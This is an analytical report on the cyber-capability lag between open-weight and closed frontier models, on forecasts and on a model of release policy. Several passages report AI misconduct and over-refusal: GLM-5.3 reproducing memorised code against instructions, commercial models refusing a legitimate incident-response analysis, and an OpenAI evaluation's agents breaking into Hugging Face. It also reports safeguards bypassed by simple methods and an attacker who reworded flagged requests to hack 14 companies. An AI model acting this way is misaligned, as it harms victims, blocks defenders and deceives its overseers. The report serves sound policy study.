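AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, did this for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts per task. It also used simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, including The Last Ones, where the attack has 32 steps.

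| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | None (did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. On the 32-step attack, however, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier, since Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and had never been the best closed model at hacking.

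GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the long attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill needed at that step or had trouble sticking to a long plan. Small differences in reliability matter much more in a long attack. A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 38% of runs, while one that succeeds 94% of the time would do so in only 14%, even though the two look almost equal on single tasks. AISI still gives the long attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. The short tasks are also limited, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level.

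The method tends to understate how long a capability stays closed. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and every four months a new open model comes out that matches the closed models of four months earlier. Evaluators who test each open model on its release will always find a lag of four months. But a capability that closed models gained just after the matched date won't appear in an open model until the next release, nearly eight months after closed models gained it. The average delay is six months.

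### A shorter lag, but not a smaller gap in ability

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models. The lag has since fallen to 4 to 7 months, but the gap in ability has not necessarily narrowed. Closed models were also improving faster, so each month of lag now represents a larger difference in ability.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. AISI measures these capabilities by the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model can reliably complete. At the older rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means the best closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open models could. At the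 newer rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So the gap in ability may have stayed the same or grown slightly.

A hospital that needs to fix its software before criminals get a particular capability should look at the lag in months. The gap in ability is more useful for judging whether defenders with the best closed models can still find flaws that attackers with open models can't.

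### Why other estimates differ

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the general lag of open models was about three months up to October 2025 and has been about four months since January 2026. Its estimates come from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, so they aren't specific to hacking. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, uses an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones in general abilities.

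A single model's lag can also differ by subject. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the six-months-older GPT-5.2 overall, but on cyber tasks it roughly matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the lag in cyber also holds for biology, or that the overall lag holds for either.

Even within cybersecurity, the lag ranges from zero to more than seven months. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding a common kind of access-control flaw, compared with 37% for a Claude coding agent. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said no open model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

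Which lag matters depends on how much of the work an attacker needs AI to do. A skilled criminal can plan an operation and use AI only for parts of it, so the relevant lag is the one on short tasks, perhaps four or five months. A novice who needs AI to do everything has to wait until open models can carry out long attacks.

People who want to run a model on their own computer face a further delay. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest open models need much more hardware. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are data-centre chips. A smaller state or an established criminal group can afford these, so it can run the model as soon as the weights are released. A lone hacker may have to rent the hardware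 or wait for a smaller model of similar ability.

Saxe expects criminals to sell each other access to privately hosted open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. If he is right, Epoch's consumer-hardware lag matters mainly to people who don't trust such sellers. He argues that the main attraction of private hosting is secrecy, because the developer of a closed model keeps logs that can later expose an attacker's methods and targets.

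The open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that, at listed prices, a full-length run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Retrying cheaply helps most against targets that nobody monitors, because a failed attempt on a monitored target may alert the defenders.

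### Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers

Capabilities also spread when other developers train their own models. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown model the performance $p$ that a developer can get from an investment $i$ in computing:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. This produces an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys better performance each year. The performance effect benefits the leaders too.

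Suppose a dangerous capability costs $300 million to train today and the cost falls threefold a year. That rate is realistic, because the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years and the computing needed by image-recognition algorithms halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut training costs about 3.6-fold a year.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | What the leader's $300 million would have cost to match today |
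| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $900 million |
| 2 | $33 million | $2.7 billion |
| 3 | $11 million | $8.1 billion |
| 4 | $3.7 million | $24 billion |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $73 billion |

If a capability costs $C$ today, a developer with a budget of $B$ can reach it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln 3}$$

years. A developer with $10 million has to wait 3.1 years, and one with $1 million has to wait 5.2 years. By the time the $10 million developer has caught up with today's frontier, the leader's $300 million buys a model that would cost more than $8 billion to train today.

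If budgets stay constant, the smaller developer stays 3.1 years behind. But the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others. If the leader triples its budget every year and the smaller developer keeps spending $10 million, the lag grows by a year every year. A capability that the leader reaches two years from now would take the smaller developer another 5.1 years to reach.

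Pilz, Heim and Brown note an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where the leader has little left to gain and others can catch up. Some kinds of cyberattack could fit this description. For example, once a model can reliably break into poorly protected small firms, a better model would give attackers little extra advantage against them.

The waits in this example are years, while the measured open-weight lags are months, because an open release lets everyone else skip the training cost. Z.AI and its competitors spend heavily on training, but a criminal who downloads the model pays only to run it. Only one developer has to release such a model for others to get it, and the access effect determines how many developers could.

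Even a developer's own costs can be lower than the price of a new model suggests. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. The releases were a little over two months apart. Distillation may also help followers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of distilling Anthropic's technology. If followers depend on distillation, they should lag furthest where closed models refuse to answer, which could include building exploits.

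While the leading models stay ahead, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit those flaws with weaker open models. Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt that this approach works in every field, and suggest that in biotechnology attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have a better model.

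### Forecasts of an open model at the level of Mythos Preview

With a lag of 4 to 7 months from April 2026, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warned against this extrapolation because its results predate Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored well above the previous trend. Open models might take longer to match an unusually large jump.

Most published forecasts were slower:

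| Forecast | What it predicted | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS | A rival state could reach this level, based on a seven-month lag | November 2026 or sooner |
| Anthropic, as SC Media reported | Many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027, if counted from the announcement |
| Flare | An open-weight model would probably exist within 6 to 18 months | November 2026 to November 2027 |

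Flare, a company that sells threat monitoring, published its forecast on 22 May in *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* (2026). It separately estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months for running such a model to become cheap enough for criminals to automate whole attacks. The separate estimate is useful because a model can be free to download but still too expensive for most criminals to use.

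In an intermediate forecast that is easier to check, IAPS expected adversaries to reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September 2026. GLM-5.2 reached that level on AISI's short tasks in June, three months early.

### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In joint tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it got further in the 32-step attack than any earlier open model. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights.

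If a single success counts as catching up, open models caught up in under four months. Kimi K3 still fell short of the 22 steps averaged by the original version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in three of ten runs. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The nine failures would matter more against a network with active defenders.

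Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Kimi K3 took full control of the program on none of them, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 on average. AISI and CAISI ran only a limited set of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but a gap this large leaves little doubt that it was behind.

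GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.AI announced it on 14 August, and in the company's own tests it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, a more recent Anthropic model, at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but much lower at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that nobody had independently verified these scores. Z.AI published the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

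Anthropic published its own comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 in GLM-5.3's. The real interval is probably wider, because many of the attempts targeted the same flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored zero.

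Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concluded that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models and has called for regulation, so it benefits if people think open models are dangerous. However, CAISI's assessment is consistent with their conclusion. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that US government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems. Four months before GLM-5.3's release is late April, within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement.

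GLM-5.3 may have achieved some of its scores through memorisation. In separate coding tests, the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, despite instructions not to. The same could happen in tests that use published flaws. But Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device software, which it couldn't have memorised.

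Open models have done less well on long attacks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, attributed the gap between open and closed models mostly to reliability over long operations, not basic knowledge of cybersecurity.

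By the end of October 2026, an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, with a lag of less than five months. This was near the early end of the range that AISI's lag implied and earlier than Flare's range. IAPS's wording, "or sooner", allowed for it. For long attacks carried out without human help, the record shows only that open models can sometimes complete an attack that no model could complete before April.

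GLM-5.3 also illustrates the performance effect. It caught up with Mythos Preview, but by then there was a better closed model. A forecast that open models will cause harm once they reach a fixed level of capability can therefore come true even while closed models stay well ahead.

### Looking for misuse

The safeguards on GLM-5.3 are unlikely to stop a determined criminal. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple methods in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards.

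In a post in early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he saw little public evidence of change, even though GLM-5.3's weights had been available for more than a month. He concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos itself in April would have increased cybersecurity incidents without causing a disaster.

A few weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He described a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people were calling "Black October", and more reports of hacks.

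A rise in disclosed flaws isn't alone evidence of more crime, because defenders also use AI to find and report flaws. Faster attacks wouldn't be clear evidence about GLM-5.3 either, because attacks were already getting faster before its release. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit had already fallen from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026.

The best-documented case of an unskilled attacker from this period involved closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He often gave the models only vague instructions and let them work out the rest. They flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around each one by rewording the request.

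Uren thinks the same man could now do this with an open model on his own computer, which is plausible. But if closed models already helped him, an open model of the same ability would have added little to the harm he caused. It would mainly have reduced his risk of being caught.

Flare claims that criminals already use open models heavily, particularly for phishing. It gives two examples, the phishing kits EvilTokens and Kali365. Their creators used AI to write the software, and their users rely on AI to write convincing emails. Flare doesn't identify the models involved, so the examples are better evidence that criminals use AI than that they depend on open models. Both examples also predate GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

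A lack of documented cases is weak evidence that open models are harmless, because an attacker who runs one privately leaves no logs with a developer. Investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, or that one was used at all. The Addis Ababa case became known because researchers obtained a copy of the attacker's working files. If investigators could identify the model in only 5% of attacks that used an open one, 20 such attacks would have a 36% chance of producing no documented case.

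Two months is also too short to tell whether the risk of a rare disaster has risen. In Halstead and Righetti's worm model, an AI that did all the work for a quarter of lone professional hackers would raise the annual chance of a major attack from 4.2% to about 25%. Even then, the chance of no major attack in any two months would be 95%, compared with 99% without such an AI. We therefore can't tell from a September and October without a major attack whether the risk has risen sixfold or not at all.

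A change in common crime would be detectable sooner because such crime happens often, but the available damage totals are too uncertain to show even the 27% rise estimated for open weights at this level.

A documented attack with GLM-5.3 would not prove that its release caused the harm. The attacker might have succeeded with an older open model, a closed one or no AI at all. A rise in successful attacks by people who had previously failed would be stronger evidence, especially if it followed the release of a more capable open model. Saxe predicted a criminal market in hosted open models, which would also be informative. Its sellers would have to advertise, so investigators could find them without tracing an attack to a particular model.

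## A model of who is delayed when a model is withheld

In less than five months, an open model roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the wait differs between actors. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal the closed model sooner, while a small hospital may be unable to run the open one when it arrives. In a 2026 preprint that models these differences, Daniel Commey argues that withholding a model delays only actors who have no other route to a similar capability, and that it can delay defenders more than the attackers who worry the developer most.

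Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute while the developer withholds the AI model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so their numbers grow when access becomes public. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and software maintainers that would use the AI model for protection. Commey chose the input values as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, so his model can't forecast harm. It does help to show what an argument about delay has to assume.

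### A constant chance of finding a substitute

Commey gives each group a constant acquisition rate, $\lambda$. In any short period $dt$, an actor without an adequate substitute finds one with probability $\lambda\,dt$. The chance of still having none at time $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the mean wait is $1/\lambda$. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give mean waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance.

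A constant rate implies that an adversary who has tried for a year is no closer to success than one who starts today. That assumption is reasonable for theft, where an opening can appear at any time, but it fits independent development badly, because a team that has trained models for a year has made progress.

The rates for separate routes add. An actor is still waiting only if every route has failed so far, and for independent routes the chance of that is a product:

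$$e^{-\lambda_1 t} \times e^{-\lambda_2 t} = e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)t}$$

Suppose the adversaries' annual rate of 0.95 consists of 0.2 for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.5 for a rival's open release. Perfect security against theft would lower the rate to 0.75 and lengthen the mean wait from 1.05 to 1.33 years, an increase of a little over three months.

A developer's choices can change these rates. In Commey's account, an actor who values a capability more works harder to get it, so a more dangerous model may attract more attempts at theft. A rival can distil a model much more easily if anyone can open an account, but Commey treats all controlled access as one policy, whether the developer serves the public or only vetted customers.

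The assumption that adversaries and defenders acquire substitutes independently is less realistic, because when a rival publishes a model's weights, both can download them on the same day. Suppose these shared releases contribute 0.6 to each group's rate, private routes such as theft add 0.35 for adversaries, and other routes add 0.10 for defenders. The mean waits don't change, but the chance that adversaries get the capability first falls from 58% to 33%. In 57% of cases, both groups get it together. The adversaries' advantage therefore depends on routes that law-abiding defenders can't use.

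### How much release adds for each group

Immediate release raises an actor's chance of having the capability at time $t$ from $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ to 1. If the capability is worth $q$ to that actor, release adds

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

compared with withholding. With the baseline rates, that gives:

| | Added after one year | Added after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated adversaries | $0.39q$ | $0.06q$ |
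| Defenders | $0.50q$ | $0.12q$ |
| Opportunistic attackers, if they can find no substitute | $q$ | $q$ |

If $q$ is the same for everyone, release adds most to whoever would otherwise wait longest. But Commey's baseline treats the capability as slightly more useful to adversaries ($q$ = 1.10) than to defenders ($q$ = 0.95), so release adds more to adversaries at any date in the first seven months and more to defenders after that. Commey also gives an example in which defenders find substitutes much faster, at a rate of 1.5 a year compared with 0.2 for adversaries. In that example, release has added 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after one year.

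The formula measures capability, not harm, so choosing between release and restriction also requires a value for each group's use of the capability. With $q$ set to 1 for all three groups, suppose that a unit of capability does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's. After one year, release then adds 1.39 units of harm and prevents 0.50. If opportunistic attackers do only a tenth as much harm per unit, release adds 0.49 and prevents 0.50, which is nearly a tie. Any lasting harm from being unable to withdraw the weights would then shift the balance towards restriction, and any benefit from wider use outside security would shift it back towards release.

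### Can defenders finish first?

Developers can try to reduce the defenders' disadvantage by giving some defenders the model early, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This head start helps only if those defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time $\tau$.

Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate $\mu$. The probability density of finishing at time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}$, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

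$$\int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t} e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning a race without a deadline, and the bracket reduces it because the window ends. Commey sets $\mu$ at 2.5 a year, a mean time of 4.8 months. The table gives the chance of success for a one-year window. Only the first row uses Commey's value for the adversaries. The other two rows are illustrations based on 5.5 months, the middle of the range AISI measured for open models.

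| Adversaries' wait | Chance that defenders finish first |
| --- | --- |
| Constant rate of 0.95 a year (mean 12.6 months) | 70% |
| Illustration: constant rate of 2.18 a year (mean 5.5 months) | 53% |
| Illustration: exactly 5.5 months | 68% |

The last two rows have the same mean wait but differ by 15 percentage points. With a constant rate of 2.18 a year, adversaries have a 17% chance of finding a substitute in the first month, when few defenders have finished, but with a fixed wait they have no chance that early. A rival's release is closer to a fixed wait because training a model takes time, whereas theft could happen in the first week. The formula can combine the two if $\tau$ is the date of the rival's release and $\lambda$ covers only theft. With a release at 5.5 months and a theft rate of 0.2 a year, the chance is 66%.

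At the baseline rates, making the one-year window permanent raises the chance of success only from 70% to 72%, whereas doubling the speed of deployment within the one-year window raises it to 84%. In one of Commey's examples, with slow defenders ($\mu$ of 0.5) and fast adversaries ($\lambda$ of 4), a full year gives only an 11% chance of success. He recommends tying an early-access programme to milestones such as tested patches, because the number of months alone is a poor measure of protection.

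The 70% is for a single representative deployment. If ten organisations each work independently at the baseline rate, the chance that all ten finish before the adversaries find a substitute is only 36%, even with no deadline. This matters for a worm or any other attack that needs only one unprotected organisation to start.

The formula also leaves out leaks from the chosen recipients. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. These people did not have a copy of the weights, and Anthropic could cut off their access. A criminal group with the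 same access might still have had time to find some flaws before any defender had patched them.

### Four policies compared

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. For each policy, he adds up the yearly benefits minus the yearly harm, discounting later years, and then subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The scores are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

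| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of tested points where it wins | Where it tends to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes |
| Defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from broad defensive use |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse |
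| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very low misuse |

Commey picked a range for each of thirteen inputs, spread 2,048 test points evenly over those ranges, and calculated the share of points at which each policy won. Nobody has shown that the real values are equally likely to lie anywhere in the ranges, so the 44% share for open weights with safeguards does not mean they have a 44% chance of being the best policy. The shares also depend on how wide the ranges are. When he widened them, the share for controlled access rose from 18.3% to 32.3%, and when he narrowed them, it fell to 7.7%.

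Controlled access wins 25.3% of the points in the quarter of the range where adversaries acquire substitutes most slowly, and 12.9% in the quarter where they acquire them fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. Within these ranges, the case for control therefore depends more on how much harm casual attackers would do than on how quickly sophisticated ones find substitutes. The share for controlled access also falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness increase.

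At the baseline, the best early-access window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as advice, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. Many of this policy's 642 wins are also very narrow, 118 of them by less than 0.01 units.

The model's treatment of catastrophes is its weakest part for anyone worried about engineered epidemics. The yearly discount rate is 0.35, so harm ten years from now counts for only 3% as much as harm today. Open weights stay available for all ten years, but the danger of a late catastrophe hardly affects the result unless the analyst includes it in the one-time cost. Commey sets that cost at 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. If it were 0.73, controlled access would beat releasing those weights immediately. Since the units don't convert into deaths or dollars, nobody can check whether 0.38 is too low.

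The baseline also assumes that safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. That figure may be too high for some models. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple methods in most of their tests, although a casual user might give up sooner than a researcher.

### How smaller states could get a substitute

Smaller states belong to two of Commey's groups. A government that wants to attack a neighbour is a sophisticated adversary, with more money and legal cover than a criminal gang. The country's hospitals and power companies are defenders, and a foreign developer may leave them out of an early-access programme.

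An open release is the easiest route for most of them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, and recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. A government can buy or rent that much hardware, but few hospitals can. For capabilities that open models reach, the open-weight lag is therefore roughly the longest that a state with a modest data centre would have to wait.

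Resold access is quicker, because the buyer can use a closed model while it is still at the frontier. In China, where Anthropic doesn't sell access, the trade is quite open. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar services. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, covers the servers that hide where such requests come from. The article's headline gives 80,000 servers but its summary gives 10,800, so the size of the trade is uncertain. But a reseller can't easily remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can still close accounts.

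Distillation can produce a model that the copier controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. MiniMax, one of the three developers, redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic says copies made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

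The scale seems to have grown since then. The Russian computing magazine Хакер's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million requests between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also describes a market in saved conversations, where the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. A state could buy such records without contacting the developer.

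It is much less clear how much distillation shortens the wait. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says it makes development significantly faster. But some details in the advisory can't be right. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1, which came out seven months before GPT-5. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common industry practice. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying rather than from its developers' own work.

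A copier needs chips and engineers as well as a capable model to start from. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Even Chinese companies are short of chips. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive wanted 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Most smaller states would have more trouble getting chips than DeepSeek did.

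For the same reason, independent development is likely to be their slowest route. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that continued, a state with a thousandth of a leading developer's budget would wait five years to train a model as capable as today's best.

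A state that stole a frontier model would not have to train its own. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that assessors put both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Security at that level may stop criminals but not the best state hackers. Anthropic conceded in August that its security was insufficient against government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level. None of this is evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. It is also weak evidence about what most smaller states could steal, because their hackers are less capable than China's, though a few, such as North Korea, have strong hacking units.

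Nearly all of this evidence concerns China, a great power with its own frontier developers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions the only other country, Russia, and says only that distillation may be helping it. The Chinese cases show that these routes exist, but we can't infer from them the acquisition rate for a country with a tenth of the engineers. Many smaller states may instead receive the resulting models when a Chinese developer publishes the weights. Commey notes that US chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

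None of the works cited here contains a quantitative forecast of how much risk would rise if frontier AI spread to smaller states. The closest they come is one class of attacker in Halstead and Righetti's worm model, 10 to 50 states such as North Korea and Iran. Their estimates of 4% for willingness and 33% for ability give a 1.3% chance of an attack a year. As an illustration, if AI raised ability to 100%, that chance would rise to 4%, adding about $1 billion a year in expected harm at $39 billion per attack. With 57% willingness, the median among the four experts in their survey, the same change would add about $15 billion a year. These figures cover only worms, and Righetti's epidemic model leaves out states.

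### When a state already has a substitute

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, whether it built, stole or downloaded it. Withholding the new model then doesn't reduce that state's capability, but it may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. The difference in welfare between open weights with safeguards and controlled access is

$$\frac{\Delta b + \Delta h_D - \Delta m}{\rho} - \Delta I$$

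where $\Delta h_D$ is the yearly harm that defenders at home could prevent with the released model, $\Delta m$ is the extra yearly cost of opportunistic misuse, $\Delta b$ is the change in other yearly benefits, $\Delta I$ is the extra one-time cost, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The state's own attacks don't appear because they are the same under both policies.

In the baseline, $\Delta b$ is 0.26, $\Delta m$ is 0.21 and $\Delta I$ is 0.38. Release is better if defenders prevent at least 0.084 units of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse does twice as much harm, they have to prevent 0.29 units a year. So even when the state already has what it needs, the decision can still depend on attackers who have nothing to do with that state.

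Controlled access sometimes hampers defenders. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's response team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Commey points out that nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how long an exemption would have taken. A developer could avoid the problem without publishing weights by offering vetted responders an emergency service with fewer restrictions.

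The argument about existing substitutes is easy to apply too broadly, because a substitute is adequate only for particular tasks. GLM-5.3, for example, is a better substitute for Mythos Preview at building exploits than at long attacks. A state that has GLM-5.3 would also gain from the release of a better model, but the formula assumes it would gain nothing, which is rarely true when the released model is at the frontier.

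### Marginal risk and attackers without substitutes

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for judging a release by its marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and older technology. An open model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine or an existing chatbot gives the same help. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specifying the threat, estimating the existing risk, examining the existing defences, gathering evidence of the added risk, considering how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and stating the uncertainty and assumptions.

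Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk for cyberattacks or bioweapons. This doesn't mean the risk was low. The six steps require the same quantities that later risk models have tried to estimate, such as the success rate of attackers without AI.

Commey's formula shows when the marginal-risk argument is strong. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, an immediate release leaves them only 6% better off after three years than withholding would. The counterargument is that opportunistic attackers don't steal weights or run thousands of fake accounts. If their acquisition rate is close to zero, release gives them nearly the whole capability, even if spy agencies already have substitutes. Safeguards that an expert can remove in an afternoon may also stop many of these attackers.

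Defenders of open release can answer that opportunistic attackers have substitutes. They can download last year's open model or, like the man in Addis Ababa, reword a request until a closed model agrees to it. That is a fair point about ordinary crime, so $q$ for these attackers should be the improvement over the best tool they can already use. The improvement may be small when several similar open models are available and large when a release lets people run whole attacks they couldn't run before. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable and the harm they would do.

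His three groups also leave out an important kind of attacker, the lone person who wants to cause an epidemic. This person isn't casual and might spend months on the attempt, but can't steal or train a model. Such people have few substitutes for a withheld AI model and could do enormous harm. His model averages them into a steady level of harm from opportunistic misuse, so a rise in their chance of success barely changes the result unless the analyst adds it separately.

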